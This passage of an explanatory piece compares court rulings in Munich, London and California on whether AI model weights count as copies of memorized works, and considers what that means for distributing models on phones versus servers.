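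The Munich and London rulings differ partly because the facts did. The Munich court had outputs that reproduced specific works, while the London court accepted that the weights stored no copies of the photographs. The extraction research supports judging each model and work separately, because the same model can memorize one book and not another.

American courts have not settled the question either. In August 2024, a federal judge in California allowed artists to go ahead with a claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains compressed copies of their works. The judge found only that the claim was plausible, and the artists still had to prove it.

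Copyright could be a problem for a company that ships models on phones, though it is unlikely to be one for an army with a captured drone. If a model's weights count as copies of the works it memorized, each customer who downloads the app may receive another copy, and the company would have distributed millions of copies. Keeping the same model on a server would involve far fewer copies, though the developer would still have made the first one.
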